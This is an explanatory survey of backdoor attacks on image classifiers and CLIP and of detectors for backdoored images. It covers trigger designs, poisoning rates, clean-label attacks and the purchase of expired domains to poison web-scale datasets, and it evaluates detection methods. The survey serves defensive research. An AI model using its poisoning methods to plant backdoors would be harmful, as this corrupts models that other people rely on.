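# Detecting Backdoored Images with a Clean Vision-Language Model

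## Backdoored images and how CLIP represents them

An image classifier learns from labeled pictures to assign new ones to a fixed set of classes. A backdoor attack exploits this dependence on training data to make the model behave normally on ordinary pictures but output a label the attacker chose whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, is present. A picture that carries the trigger is a backdoored image, whether it is in a training set or is given to a model already in use. One way to find backdoored images is to examine pictures one at a time with a separate model that relates images to text and that the attacker has not tampered with. The usual choice is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021.

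### A sticker on a stop sign

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) developed what became the standard example. They started with a detector that classifies US traffic signs as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. They added copies of stop-sign pictures to its training data, with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note covering the bottom of the sign, and labelled those copies "speed limit". The retrained model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model trained without the altered copies. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

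These figures illustrate the two usual measures of an attack. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's label. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that it classifies correctly. (*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the success rate that averages over all test images, which would also count correctly classified speed-limit signs as successful attacks.) An attacker wants both numbers to be high. When clean accuracy is high, a buyer who tests the model on clean images finds little wrong, but the average can hide a drop in one class, such as the fall in accuracy on clean speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 82.9%.

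The attack works because training reinforces any feature that predicts the label. In the poisoned copies the yellow square predicts "speed limit" perfectly, so the model learns it as a shortcut. In models with this kind of backdoor, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that activated only when the trigger was present.

### From trigger to pixels

Stein, Mahyari and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Adversarial Defense*, write the BadNets operation as

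G(x) = (1 − β) ⊙ x + β ⊙ t

Here x is the clean image, t is the trigger pattern, and β is a mask the same size as the image, with a 1 where the trigger replaces a pixel and a 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

For example, four neighbouring grey pixels with brightness between 0 (black) and 255 (white) might have the values x = (120, 130, 125, 90). A white trigger covers the last two, so t = (255, 255, 255, 255) and β = (0, 0, 1, 1). The first term is then (120, 130, 0, 0), the second is (0, 0, 255, 255), and their sum is (120, 130, 255, 255). The same sum applies to each of the red, green and blue grids in a colour image. The 3 × 3 white square that *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) gives as an example would replace 9 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32 × 32 image, less than 1%.

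The formula also covers translucent triggers if β can take values between 0 and 1. With β = 0.2 at every pixel, the same four pixels become (147, 155, 151, 123), and the original picture remains visible under a faint white layer.

The triggers that matter in later experiments belong to five families:

- **Patch:** a compact block, such as the yellow square, usually in a fixed place.
- **Scattered pixels:** a handful of changed pixels. In its smallest form this is one bright pixel in a corner, which Gu and colleagues used on handwritten digits.
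- **Watermark or blend:** a logo or second picture, laid translucently over the image.
- **Optimised faint noise:** a perturbation that the attacker computes instead of drawing. Li, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, add a penalty that keeps it inconspicuous: an L2 penalty limits the overall strength of the change, an L0 penalty the number of pixels changed.
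- **Warping:** a slight, smooth bending of the whole image. *WaNet* (2021) introduced it on the ground that people are poor at noticing such distortions and neural networks are very good at it.

Stein and colleagues test six attacks from the first four families: BadNets square, BadNets pixels, Trojan square, Trojan watermark, l2-inv and l0-inv. A Trojan trigger differs from a BadNets trigger in that the attacker computes its pattern to strongly activate chosen neurons inside the model, which makes the link to the target label easier to train. l2-inv and l0-inv are the invisible attacks of Li and colleagues.

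Abbasi and colleagues also describe semantic triggers, such as a particular style of glasses frame in a face-recognition system, and attacks in which a generator produces a different trigger for every image. Triggers that vary by image defeat defences that search for one repeated pattern.

### What the attacker alters in the training set

A poisoned example is a training image paired with a label or caption, where the attacker has altered the image, the text or both. The sticker attack alters both, which makes it a dirty-label attack. Its weakness is that anyone who looks at the example can see that the picture shows a stop sign while the label reads "speed limit".

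A clean-label attack alters only the image. The attacker puts the yellow square on pictures of speed-limit signs and leaves their correct labels alone. This alone achieves little, because the model can learn "speed limit" from the number on the sign without relying on the square. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) therefore makes the poisoned pictures hard to classify without the trigger, though they still look correctly labeled to a person. Clean-label attacks generally need more poisoned examples and succeed less often than dirty-label ones, but the gap has narrowed. *Narcissus* (2022) describes a clean-label attack that succeeds by altering 0.05% of the training set. The attacker needs only representative pictures of the target class, not knowledge of the rest of the data.

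The reverse case is the clean-image attack, in which only labels change. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) considers a company that collects its own photographs and pays outsiders to label them. A dishonest labeller could assign every photograph taken on a cloudy day to one class, and the model might then learn to associate clouds with that class. An attacker cannot produce clouds on demand, so the attack in the paper uses a less visible feature, a weighted sum of the pixel values in the bottom-right corner. The labeller gives the false label to images whose sums exceed a high threshold. When the model is in use, the attacker slightly changes the corner pixels of any picture until its sum exceeds the same threshold. No training image carries a planted pattern, and the false labels are the only evidence of the attack before training, so a detector that inspects only the images cannot find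 it at that stage.

### How CLIP turns pictures and sentences into numbers

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the text encoder turns a text into a list of the same length. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) trained the two together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, using captions instead of hand-made labels. For each batch of N pairs, training adjusts both encoders to make the embeddings of the N true pairs more similar and those of the N² − N mismatched pairs less similar. The batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with its own text and 32,767 wrong ones.

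CLIP compares embeddings by cosine similarity. It first divides each embedding by its length (normalisation), so that only direction counts. For example, the embedding (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). To compare this with a normalised text embedding, CLIP multiplies the matching entries and adds the products. With (0.8, 0.6) the result is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and with (1, 0) it is 0.6. A value of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Real embeddings have more entries; *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes a CLIP model whose embeddings have 512.

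This is enough to build a classifier without any further training, which is why the procedure has the name zero-shot classification. One writes a sentence for each class, typically "A photo of a {label}.", and computes the cosine similarity sᵢ between the image and each sentence i. A softmax then converts the similarities into probabilities:

p(i | x) = exp(sᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / τ)

The temperature τ, a number that CLIP learns in training, sets how sharply the probabilities react to small differences in similarity. For example, a picture of a stop sign might have similarity 0.28 to "A photo of a stop sign.", 0.25 to the speed-limit sentence and 0.24 to the warning sentence. If τ = 0.01, dividing by τ gives 28, 25 and 24, and the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so a gap of 0.03 in similarity is enough to give the stop-sign sentence most of the probability.

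Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy in this way on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million training images. The wording of the sentences matters. A bare class name such as "crane" could mean a bird or a machine, and the "A photo of a" template alone raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. The method was weak on some specialised tasks, including recognising German traffic signs. The detection experiments also use that traffic sign dataset.

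A second way to use CLIP, which needs no sentences, is to train a small classifier on labelled embeddings while the encoder stays frozen, so its weights do not change. On most of the datasets that Radford and colleagues tried, such classifiers beat zero-shot classification by 10 to 25 percentage points, so the embeddings contain a good deal of information that classification by class name does not use.

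A clean CLIP model never learned to associate a sticker on a stop sign with "speed limit", so the sticker should not move the image's embedding towards that label. This is why a clean model can serve as a detector. The embedding may still reflect the sticker itself, depending on how much the sticker changes the picture as a whole.

### Three hundred images in three million

An attacker can also backdoor CLIP itself, at a far lower poisoning rate (the share of training examples that the attacker has altered) than an ordinary classifier requires. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, trained CLIP models on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web images. They placed a small checkerboard patch on some of the images and replaced their captions with ones from elsewhere in the dataset that mentioned the target class. With 300 poisoned examples,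 0.01% of the data, the attack success rate in zero-shot classification was 50%. The embeddings of two unrelated natural images typically had a similarity of about 0.1, but those of two images with the patch had a similarity of 0.78, whatever else the images showed.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, repeated the patch attack at the same 0.01% rate and reached 100% attack success with one type of image encoder, a ResNet-50. They note that successful attacks on ordinary classifiers generally need 1% to 10%. But they used higher rates for other attacks on CLIP, with 0.1% for blended, warped and several other triggers and 0.07% for their clean-label version. Both teams used a few million images at most in these tests, while the original CLIP was trained on 400 million, so poisoning 0.01% of its data would mean poisoning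 40,000 images.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) found that an outsider could cheaply get that many images into a training set. Large image collections are often distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the domains have expired since the list was compiled, and anyone who buys one can choose which images later users download from it. An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image-text pairs, for $60 a year.

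Someone who buys a domain cannot edit the captions, which are fixed in the list, but can choose domains whose captions already mention the target class. To test whether this is enough, Carlini and colleagues trained a CLIP model on LAION-400M with 1,000 of its images replaced, 0.00025% of the total. In 60% of cases, the model misclassified a specific image they had picked in advance. This is easier than planting a backdoor, which has to work on any image with the trigger, so the experiment is better evidence that an attacker can get images into the training data than that those images can create a backdoor. They also searched two of the collections for signs that anyone had already carried out such an attack and found none.

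### Where a defender can act

A defender can intervene in three places. The first is the training data, where the defender can look for poisoned examples and remove them before any model is trained. The second is the trained model, which the defender can test for a backdoor or change through model repair, which adjusts the weights and is meant to remove a backdoor. The third is the stream of incoming images, where a check can stop a backdoored image before it reaches the classifier. Screening means deciding image by image what to admit, and it applies to the first and third places.

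Research on backdoor defences has concentrated on methods that act after training. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers and found that nearly 60% of defences act after training, 33% during it and less than 5% before it. They argue that this emphasis neglects the more effective stages, because a defence that starts after training has to assume that the attack has already succeeded.

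Where a defender checks for backdoored images also limits which attacks they can detect. An attacker who edits a model's weights directly, or publishes a compromised model for others to download, may leave nothing to find in the defender's training data. But the attacker still has to show the model a trigger to activate the backdoor, so a defender who checks incoming images has something to look for.

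### How to score a detector

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 images, 100 of them backdoored, and flags 90 of the backdoored images and 45 of the 900 clean ones. Its recall, or true positive rate, is the share of backdoored images it flags, which is 90 of 100, or 90%. Its false positive rate is the share of clean images it flags, which is 45 of 900, or 5%. Its precision is the share of flagged images that are backdoored, which is 90 of 135, or about 67%. Unlike the other two, precision also depends on how common backdoored images are among those examined. The same definitions apply to poisoned examples in a training set.

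Most detectors give each image a score and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, so a single pair of these figures depends on the threshold as well as on the quality of the scores. The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, so it doesn't depend on choosing one. Huang and colleagues explain it as the probability that a backdoored image scores higher than a clean one. If two backdoored images score 0.9 and 0.4 and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the backdoored image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

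A deployed detector needs a threshold, and a high AUROC does not guarantee that a good one exists. Huang and colleagues therefore also report the false positive rate at the threshold where recall reaches 95%.

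## Detection with a clean model and with the suspect model

A detector can score images with the suspect model, which may contain the backdoor, or with a reference model such as CLIP that was not trained on the poisoned data. This choice determines what the detector can measure.

In the model trained on the altered copies, the output for the stop sign changes when the yellow square appears and tends to stay changed when other parts of the picture change. Detection with the suspect model relies on this reaction, which an attacker cannot easily remove because the trigger has to work on many different images. A clean CLIP does not react this way because it never learned the association and treats the square as ordinary image content.

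Using the suspect model therefore gives a stronger signal, but to screen a training set this way, the defender must first train a model on data that may be poisoned. To screen incoming images, the defender must query the suspect model many times per image or compare each image with many texts.

### Predictions that survive a changed image

STRIP, a detector from 2019, overlays the image with other pictures and records the suspect model's prediction for each blend. If STRIP blends an ordinary stop sign with a dog, then a bridge, then a bowl of fruit, the predictions should vary. If the image carries a trigger that survives the blending, the model keeps predicting the attacker's label. STRIP measures the variation as entropy and treats low entropy as suspicious.

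SCALE-UP, from 2023, multiplies the pixel values instead. A pixel of brightness 90 becomes 180 when doubled and is capped at 255 when tripled. The detector counts how often the predicted label stays the same across the amplified versions of the image, and treats the image as suspicious if the label rarely changes.

Both methods come from work on ordinary classifiers. Niu, He and colleagues (2024), in *BDetCLIP*, reran them on backdoored CLIP models as baselines for their own detector. They fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP on 500,000 image-text pairs from Conceptual Captions, 1,500 of them poisoned, with "ant", "banana" or "basketball" as the attacker's target. They put the trigger on 15,000 of 50,000 ImageNet test images and scored all 50,000. The table gives the average AUROC over four attacks: a patch, a blended picture, and a label-consistent version of each.

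| Detector | Ant | Banana | Basketball | Time for 50,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STRIP | 0.421 | 0.459 | 0.437 | 254 min |
| SCALE-UP | 0.716 | 0.743 | 0.715 | 9 min |
| TeCo | 0.945 | 0.890 | 0.881 | 638 min |
| BDetCLIP | 0.964 | 0.946 | 0.975 | 3 min |

TeCo applies common corruptions, such as noise, fog and JPEG compression, and measures how unevenly the predictions hold up under them.

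STRIP's averages combine AUROCs of 0.527 to 0.803 on patches with AUROCs of 0.111 to 0.273 on blended triggers, which are far worse than guessing. At 0.111, STRIP rates the clean image as more suspicious than the triggered one in about 89% of pairs. This is probably because laying a second picture over a translucent trigger damages the trigger, which makes the prediction unstable. A defender who knew the trigger was translucent could reverse the score, but defenders usually don't know that. The designers of a competing method reran STRIP and SCALE-UP on a kind of model neither was built for, so these results are weak evidence of how the two perform on ordinary classifiers.

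### Descriptions that make little difference

BDetCLIP leaves the image alone and changes the text. For each class, a language model (GPT-4 in the main experiments) writes several sentences about what the class looks like. For goldfish these cover colour, body shape and fins. It also writes one sentence that has nothing to do with the class, such as a remark about sunlight on a city street, and BDetCLIP appends this to "A photo of a goldfish." The score is

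Ω(x) = Σⱼ [cos(v, dⱼ) − cos(v, rⱼ)]

Here v is the image's embedding in the suspect CLIP, dⱼ is the average embedding of the descriptions of class j, and rⱼ is the embedding of class j's name with the unrelated sentence. The sum runs over all classes because the defender doesn't know which class is right.

Suppose there are only two classes. A clean image might have similarities of 0.30 and 0.18 to the descriptions and 0.22 and 0.15 to the texts with unrelated sentences, so Ω = 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.11. The trigger largely determines a backdoored image's embedding, so the embedding reflects less of what the descriptions mention. The backdoored image might have similarities of 0.25 and 0.20 to the descriptions and 0.23 and 0.19 to the texts with unrelated sentences, so Ω = 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03. BDetCLIP flags images with low scores.

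Niu and colleagues propose setting the threshold at the lowest score in a small set of clean images. This guarantees no false alarms on those images but doesn't determine the false-alarm rate on other clean images. They report only AUROC, so their experiments don't show how many images a deployed version would miss or wrongly flag.

The method is sensitive to wording. Raising the limit on the unrelated sentence from 10 words to 30 lowered the average AUROC for the target "ant" from 0.950 to 0.862, and on the blended trigger from 0.887 to 0.644. Against BadCLIP, an attack that optimises its trigger specifically for CLIP, BDetCLIP reached an AUROC of only 0.694, below STRIP's 0.794. This may be because an optimised trigger carries more of the target's meaning than a plain patch does, and the score relies on triggers carrying little of it. BDetCLIP's AUROC rose to 0.909 after a repair by fine-tuning,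 which still left BadCLIP with a 90.2% attack success rate.

The formula can also be computed with a clean model. But a clean CLIP would still embed a goldfish with a small patch as a goldfish, and its similarities would still depend on the descriptions, which removes the reason for the low score.

### Masking the image piece by piece

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, test how much of an image they can hide before its embedding changes abruptly. They divide the image into a 16 × 16 grid and mask the 256 squares one after another in random order, passing each version through the suspect encoder. They use only the first three quarters of the sequence, because after that even clean images lose too much content.

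The embedding of a clean image changes gradually as more squares are masked. The embedding of a backdoored image hardly changes at first, because the trigger determines it and most masked squares lie elsewhere. Once the mask covers enough of the trigger, the backdoor stops working and the embedding changes abruptly to reflect what remains of the picture.

BackdoorIDS finds the jump by clustering. It multiplies the average cosine distance among the first five embeddings by a constant s to get a radius. DBSCAN, a standard algorithm that links points close together, then uses this radius to group the whole sequence. BackdoorIDS classifies the image as clean if there is one cluster and backdoored if there are more. If the first five embeddings of a backdoored image differ by 0.002 on average and s = 5, the radius is 0.01, and a later jump of 0.3 splits the sequence. For a clean image with an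 initial average distance of 0.02, the radius is 0.1, which is large enough that small steps between embeddings don't split the sequence.

The team tested five combinations of attack and model, with triggers on 5% of the test images:

| Attack | Suspect model | Test images | Recall | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | House numbers | 95.78% | 17.38% |
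| Drupe | ResNet-34 | German traffic signs | 82.75% | 19.18% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP with ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 93.08% | 28.38% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP with ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 95.84% | 25.76% |
| BadVision | LLaVA-1.5 | COCO photographs | 97.00% | 23.78% |

BackdoorIDS has high recall but also flags many clean images. In the traffic-sign test, it flagged 523 of 632 backdoored images and 2,138 of 11,998 clean ones, so about four out of five flagged images were clean. These counts give a false positive rate of 17.8%, slightly below the figure in the table. If every flagged clean image counts as an error, the model's accuracy drops from 74.99% to 55.95%. Huang, Li and colleagues report that computing the radius from more than five embeddings can bring false positives close to zero while keeping recall above that of the older methods, so their default settings are probably not the right ones for deployment.

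The detector missed 109 backdoored traffic signs. Only 49% of these produced the attacker's label, compared with 89.5% of those it caught. A detector that measures the suspect model's response tends to miss images in which the trigger doesn't work, and those do the least harm. A clean model alone contains no information about whether a trigger works, so it cannot make this distinction.

CLIPGuard uses the same effect from the other side. Where BackdoorIDS relies on the embedding staying still while ordinary content disappears, CLIPGuard searches for the one region whose removal moves it a lot. Its designers, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, mask one grid cell at a time and measure the shift

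Δᵢ = ‖eᵢ − e₀‖

where e₀ is the embedding of the full image and eᵢ the embedding with cell i masked. In the cells with large shifts, a segmentation model outlines candidate regions. CLIPGuard paints over each region in turn and combines two numbers: how far the embedding moves, and how much the image's similarity to its top predicted labels falls. If the combined score exceeds a threshold, it fills the region with plausible background and passes the repaired image on.

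The designers call this a black-box defence because it needs no access to weights, but it does need to query the suspect model. The encoder it queries is a CLIP ViT-B/16 that they poisoned themselves by adding triggers to 10% of the fine-tuning images, a much higher rate than the 0.3% in the BDetCLIP tests.

Averaged over four traditional attacks, CLIPGuard cut the attack success rate from 98.41% to 3.22% on STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and from 98.07% to 4.18% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy give no recall or false positive rate. The only indication of damage to clean images is accuracy, which fell from 90.04% to 83.95% on STL-10 and from 58.26% to 54.69% on the ImageNet subset. Some loss is to be expected, because painting over the dog in a clean photograph also moves the embedding and lowers its similarity to "dog", so a high score can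 indicate the main object as well as a trigger.

One attack in the experiments, a typographic attack, doesn't fit the contrast between clean and suspect models. It prints a misleading word on the picture and requires no poisoning, because CLIP has learned from its ordinary training data to respond to written words. Without a defence, it succeeded 95.34% of the time on STL-10. If the sticker on the stop sign had "speed limit" written on it, a clean reference model might make the same mistake as the suspect model.

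### Sparse neighbourhoods in a poisoned CLIP

Huang and colleagues, who reproduced Carlini and Terzis's patch attack on CLIP, apply the suspect-model approach to training data. They train a CLIP model on the untrusted dataset, use it to embed the examples, and remove those whose embeddings have unusually few others nearby. They then train a new model on the remaining examples.

To measure emptiness, they draw a random batch of 2,048 examples and take the distance from each image to its k-th nearest neighbour, with k = 16. Call this distance D. A refinement, the simplified local outlier factor, compares an image q with its neighbours o:

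SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σₒ D(q) / D(o)

Suppose k = 2, and D is 0.6 for an image and 0.2 and 0.3 for its two neighbours. The ratios are 3 and 2, so the score is their average, 2.5. An image scores about 1 if its surroundings are as crowded as those of its neighbours. Another variant adjusts the ratios for the local dimension of the data, but this adjustment made little difference in most of the tests.

A poisoned CLIP gives backdoored images very similar embeddings, but they still look isolated because each is compared only with the other examples in its batch. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch of 2,048 contains 0.2 poisoned examples on average, so a poisoned example is usually the only one in its batch, and its nearest neighbours are clean and far away. At a rate of 10%, the batch would contain about 205, and all 16 nearest neighbours could be poisoned too. Huang and colleagues found that the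 density scores deteriorate at 10%, and that raising k, the number of neighbours used, to 256 largely restores them. This fits the explanation, because 256 is more than the number of poisoned examples expected in a batch.

With a ResNet-50 image encoder, SLOF reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the patch attack, 0.971 on the clean-label attack and at least 0.987 on the other eight attacks. With a ViT-B/16 encoder, its AUROC was 0.964 on the patch attack and 0.715 on the clean-label attack. The clean-label attack's low success rate on that encoder, 19%, does not by itself explain the poor detection, because the warping attack succeeded only 12.2% of the time and SLOF still detected it with an AUROC of 0.966. The team recommends using the ResNet for detection and then training any encoder on the cleaned data.

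Removing the 10% of examples with the highest scores and retraining reduced the patch attack's success rate from 100% to 0% and ImageNet accuracy from 17.0% to 16.2%. Two attacks still worked some of the time, one using a photo filter as the trigger (9.6%) and the other combining three triggers with different targets (15.0%). Scoring the dataset took 15 minutes on four A100 processors. Training the model that supplies the embeddings took about 100 processor-hours, and the replacement model has to be trained after that.

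### A rerun with 7% recall

These near-perfect scores date from 2025. A year later, the same detector did very badly in another team's tests.

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared several data filters on 19 attacks. On average, the local-density detector removed 7.41% of the poisoned examples and 3.76% of the clean ones, which is only slightly better than removing examples at random.

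The choice of attacks explains part of this. Nine of the 19 attacks target models that generate text about images, a kind of model the detector's designers did not study. But the comparison also includes the patch attack on Conceptual Captions, which is close to the setting of the original tests. The detector performed at chance level there, removing 4.80% of the poisoned examples and 4.95% of the clean ones.

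One possible explanation is that the rerun used a clean encoder. A public CLIP model would embed the patch as ordinary image content, so images containing it would not be expected to lie apart from the rest. The description of the setup does not name the encoder used for this detector. It mentions official implementations and recommended configurations, which would mean training on the poisoned data, but it also assumes a defender who uses public encoders to filter the data before training.

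A separate measurement in *TraceGuard* is compatible with the explanation. For five attacks, Li, Xiao and colleagues tested how well the density of an image's neighbourhood separates poisoned from clean examples. At a false positive rate of 5%, this density identified 3% to 7% of the poisoned examples in four attacks. It identified 75% in the fifth, probably because that attack picks its images from one visual neighbourhood.

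The 7.41% has other possible explanations. The patch test used a corpus of 100,000 pairs, compared with 2.3 million in the original experiments, and a CLIP trained on so few pairs would have poor embeddings. The detector also removed nothing on three of the 19 corpora, which could mean it was misconfigured. Running it on one corpus with a clean encoder and again with a poisoned one would settle the question. Until then, the 7.41% is a reason to be cautious about using the detector outside its original setting, but only weak evidence against the idea behind it.

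### Four signals in a clean model

A clean model offers no reaction to the trigger, so a detector built on one needs something else to measure. There are four main options:

- A trace of the trigger in the embedding. The yellow square changes the picture and therefore moves the embedding a little. If it moves many images in a similar way, a detector can learn the pattern from examples, as the prompt-tuned detector of Stein and colleagues does. This works on training images and on incoming ones, but a faint trigger may leave too small a trace.
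- A mismatch between image and label. A clean CLIP gives a stop sign low similarity to "speed limit", whatever is stuck on it. This requires a label or caption to check, and it fails when the attacker leaves a correct label in place.
- A relation across many examples. An attacker has to repeat an association often enough for a model to learn it, and the repetition may be visible in the dataset even if each pair looks plausible. TraceGuard searches for such patterns with a frozen CLIP. A single incoming image offers nothing to compare.
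- Disagreement with the suspect model's output. If the suspect model outputs "speed limit" and CLIP's best match is "stop sign", one of them is wrong. This requires both models, and a reference model that is good at the task.

In the rerun by Li, Xiao and colleagues, the second signal's effectiveness depended heavily on the attack. A simple filter on the similarity between image and caption removed 97.40% of the poisoned examples in the patch attack, at a false positive rate of 4.55%, but none in Shadowcast, which pairs images with plausible texts.

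Disagreement is similar to the mismatch test, but it uses the suspect model's output in place of the label. It recovers some of the advantage of reading the suspect model, because a trigger that fails to change that model's output causes no disagreement. The test is less reliable when the reference model makes errors. CLIP is poor at recognising German traffic signs without further training, so it would disagree with a good classifier about many clean images of them.

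### Triggers and natural features

Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that all such detection is limited because, without assumptions about the data, nothing distinguishes a trigger from a natural feature.

Suppose 300 pictures in a large collection contain a small checkerboard, and all 300 have captions about bananas. An attacker may have planted them, or a fruit importer may have stamped its checkerboard logo on its product photographs. The files could be identical in both cases, and so could any model trained on them. A detector that receives only the files and the model must then give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

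Practical detectors get around this by relying on assumptions about triggers. The local-density detector relies on poisoned examples being rare and isolated. BackdoorIDS relies on no natural feature dominating an embedding the way a trigger does, but its false positive rates of 17% to 28% suggest that many clean images violate this assumption, at least at the default settings. A reference model adds information from outside the dataset about which images and words usually go together. This information is useful for identifying unusual associations, but the importer's logo would be unusual too.

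Conceptual Captions contains what Huang and colleagues regard as an unintentional backdoor. Their local-density detector picked out a group of similar birthday-cake pictures that appear 798 times with the same caption, and a pattern recovered from a model trained on the data worked as a trigger. Flagging these pictures is a success for a defender who wants a model without exploitable shortcuts, but a false alarm for one who wants to find attackers.

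Tests on datasets without any planted examples give a rough idea of how much harmless data TraceGuard removes. It removed 5% to 10% of each of three single-source datasets and 20% of a mixture of sources. In the mixture, it removed 41.42% of the examples from Conceptual Captions but only 5.73% of those from one part of COCO, another collection of captioned photographs. Part of this removal is due to a design choice unrelated to the theoretical limit, because TraceGuard selects the top 1% even when it finds no clear group of suspicious examples. But it removed far more than 1%, so it found patterns that met its criteria even though none came from an attacker.

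## Training a detector on frozen CLIP embeddings

Of the four signals in a clean model, only the trigger's trace in the embedding can be detected from the picture alone. The detector must first learn what such traces look like, so Stein and colleagues trained it on pictures to which they had added known triggers. They posted their paper, *Proactive Adversarial Defense*, in December 2024, last revised it in April 2025, and presented it that October at MILCOM, an IEEE conference on military communications.

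### Three vectors in place of three words

CLIP's text encoder starts by looking up a vector for each word, so "a photo of" enters the network as three vectors. Prompt tuning trains such vectors on labelled examples while the model stays frozen. The trained vectors need not correspond to any real word. CoOp (2022) introduced prompt tuning for CLIP as a way to adapt the model to a new classification task with little compute.

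The task here has two classes. The detector puts the same three learnable vectors in front of the word "clean" and in front of the word "backdoored":

[p₁] [p₂] [p₃] clean

[p₁] [p₂] [p₃] backdoored

The frozen text encoder turns these into two text embeddings, T_clean and T_back, and the frozen image encoder turns the picture into an embedding V. After normalisation, each class gets a score, which is the cosine similarity multiplied by a fixed scale λ:

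s_clean = λ (V · T_clean), s_back = λ (V · T_back)

Multiplying by λ = 100 is the same as dividing by a temperature of 0.01. A softmax converts the two scores into probabilities, and the loss for a training image is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability assigned to the correct class. Training uses the gradient of this loss to adjust only the numbers in p₁, p₂ and p₃. When in use, the detector picks the class with the higher score.

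Suppose a picture of a stop sign has the yellow square on it, so the correct answer is "backdoored". Before training, its similarity might be 0.23 to the "clean" text and 0.22 to the "backdoored" text. With λ = 100, the scores are 23 and 22, the probability of "backdoored" is 27%, and the loss is 1.31. After training, the similarities might be 0.21 and 0.24. The scores are then 21 and 24, the probability of "backdoored" is 95%, the loss is 0.05, and the detector flags the picture. Training changes the embeddings of the two texts but leaves the picture's embedding the same.

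This makes the detector simpler than its architecture suggests. It flags a picture when V · T_back is greater than V · T_clean, which is the same as

V · (T_back − T_clean) > 0

The two text embeddings are the same for every image, so their difference is a fixed direction w. The detector classifies an image by the sign of its embedding's dot product with w, which makes it a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings. It can detect a new kind of trigger only if that trigger shifts embeddings along w in roughly the same way as the training triggers did.

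BDetCLIP also compares a picture with two kinds of text, but it doesn't train them, and it takes its embeddings from the suspect model.

### Five known attacks and a sixth

Stein and colleagues ran the experiment on two datasets of small images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. GTSRB, the German traffic sign dataset, has 39,209 training and 12,630 test images of 43 kinds of sign. The researchers used the six attacks from the first section: BadNets square, BadNets pixels, Trojan square, Trojan watermark, l2-inv and l0-inv. In each run, they trained the detector on clean images and images from five of the attacks, then tested it on clean images and images from the sixth.

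The average accuracy over the six held-out attacks was 86.20% on CIFAR-10 and 86.24% on GTSRB. On one of those attacks, scattered pixels, accuracy was only 58.89% and 60.42%, which is not far above guessing. If the averages are plain means, the detector did fairly well on the other five attacks, averaging about 92% and 91%.

In the first of two further tests of what the detector had learned, Stein and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other. Accuracy ranged from 62.75% to 81.78%, so the direction w depends partly on what the pictures show. A defender screening photographs of traffic signs would do better to train on traffic signs than on cats and trucks.

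In the second, they replaced the learned vectors with a fixed phrase, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to near chance. The people who wrote CLIP's training captions had no reason to describe pictures as "backdoored" in this sense, so the word alone gives the text encoder almost no useful information. The detector learns about triggers from the training examples.

### A different prompt for each picture

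The follow-up is *Prompt-Conditioned Vision-Language Models for Detecting Unseen Backdoor Images* (2025), a five-page paper for the 59th Asilomar Conference on Signals, Systems, and Computers, held in Pacific Grove, California, from 26 to 29 October 2025. The first paper also appeared at a conference that month, but it had already been public for ten months.

In this version Stein and colleagues add a small network that takes the picture's embedding V and outputs a vector δ. The detector adds δ to each of the three prompt vectors before they enter the text encoder:

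p′ᵢ = pᵢ + δ(V), for i = 1, 2, 3

The rest of the procedure stays the same. The idea comes from CoCoOp, a successor to CoOp. The two text embeddings now depend on the image, so the direction w does too, and the boundary between clean and backdoored images no longer has to be flat. The detector could in principle test a white square on a dark truck differently from one on a pale sky.

The added flexibility requires more parameters. The three prompt vectors have 512 entries each, or 1,536 numbers in all. The small network's two layers, which map 768 numbers to 256 and then 256 to 512, add about 328,000 more. The total is still tiny next to CLIP, but it is a lot of parameters for a detector that learns from five kinds of trigger.

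The next table gives the follow-up's accuracy on each held-out attack. The best of Stein and colleagues' three baselines on average was ResNet-18, a standard image network that they trained from scratch on the same task.

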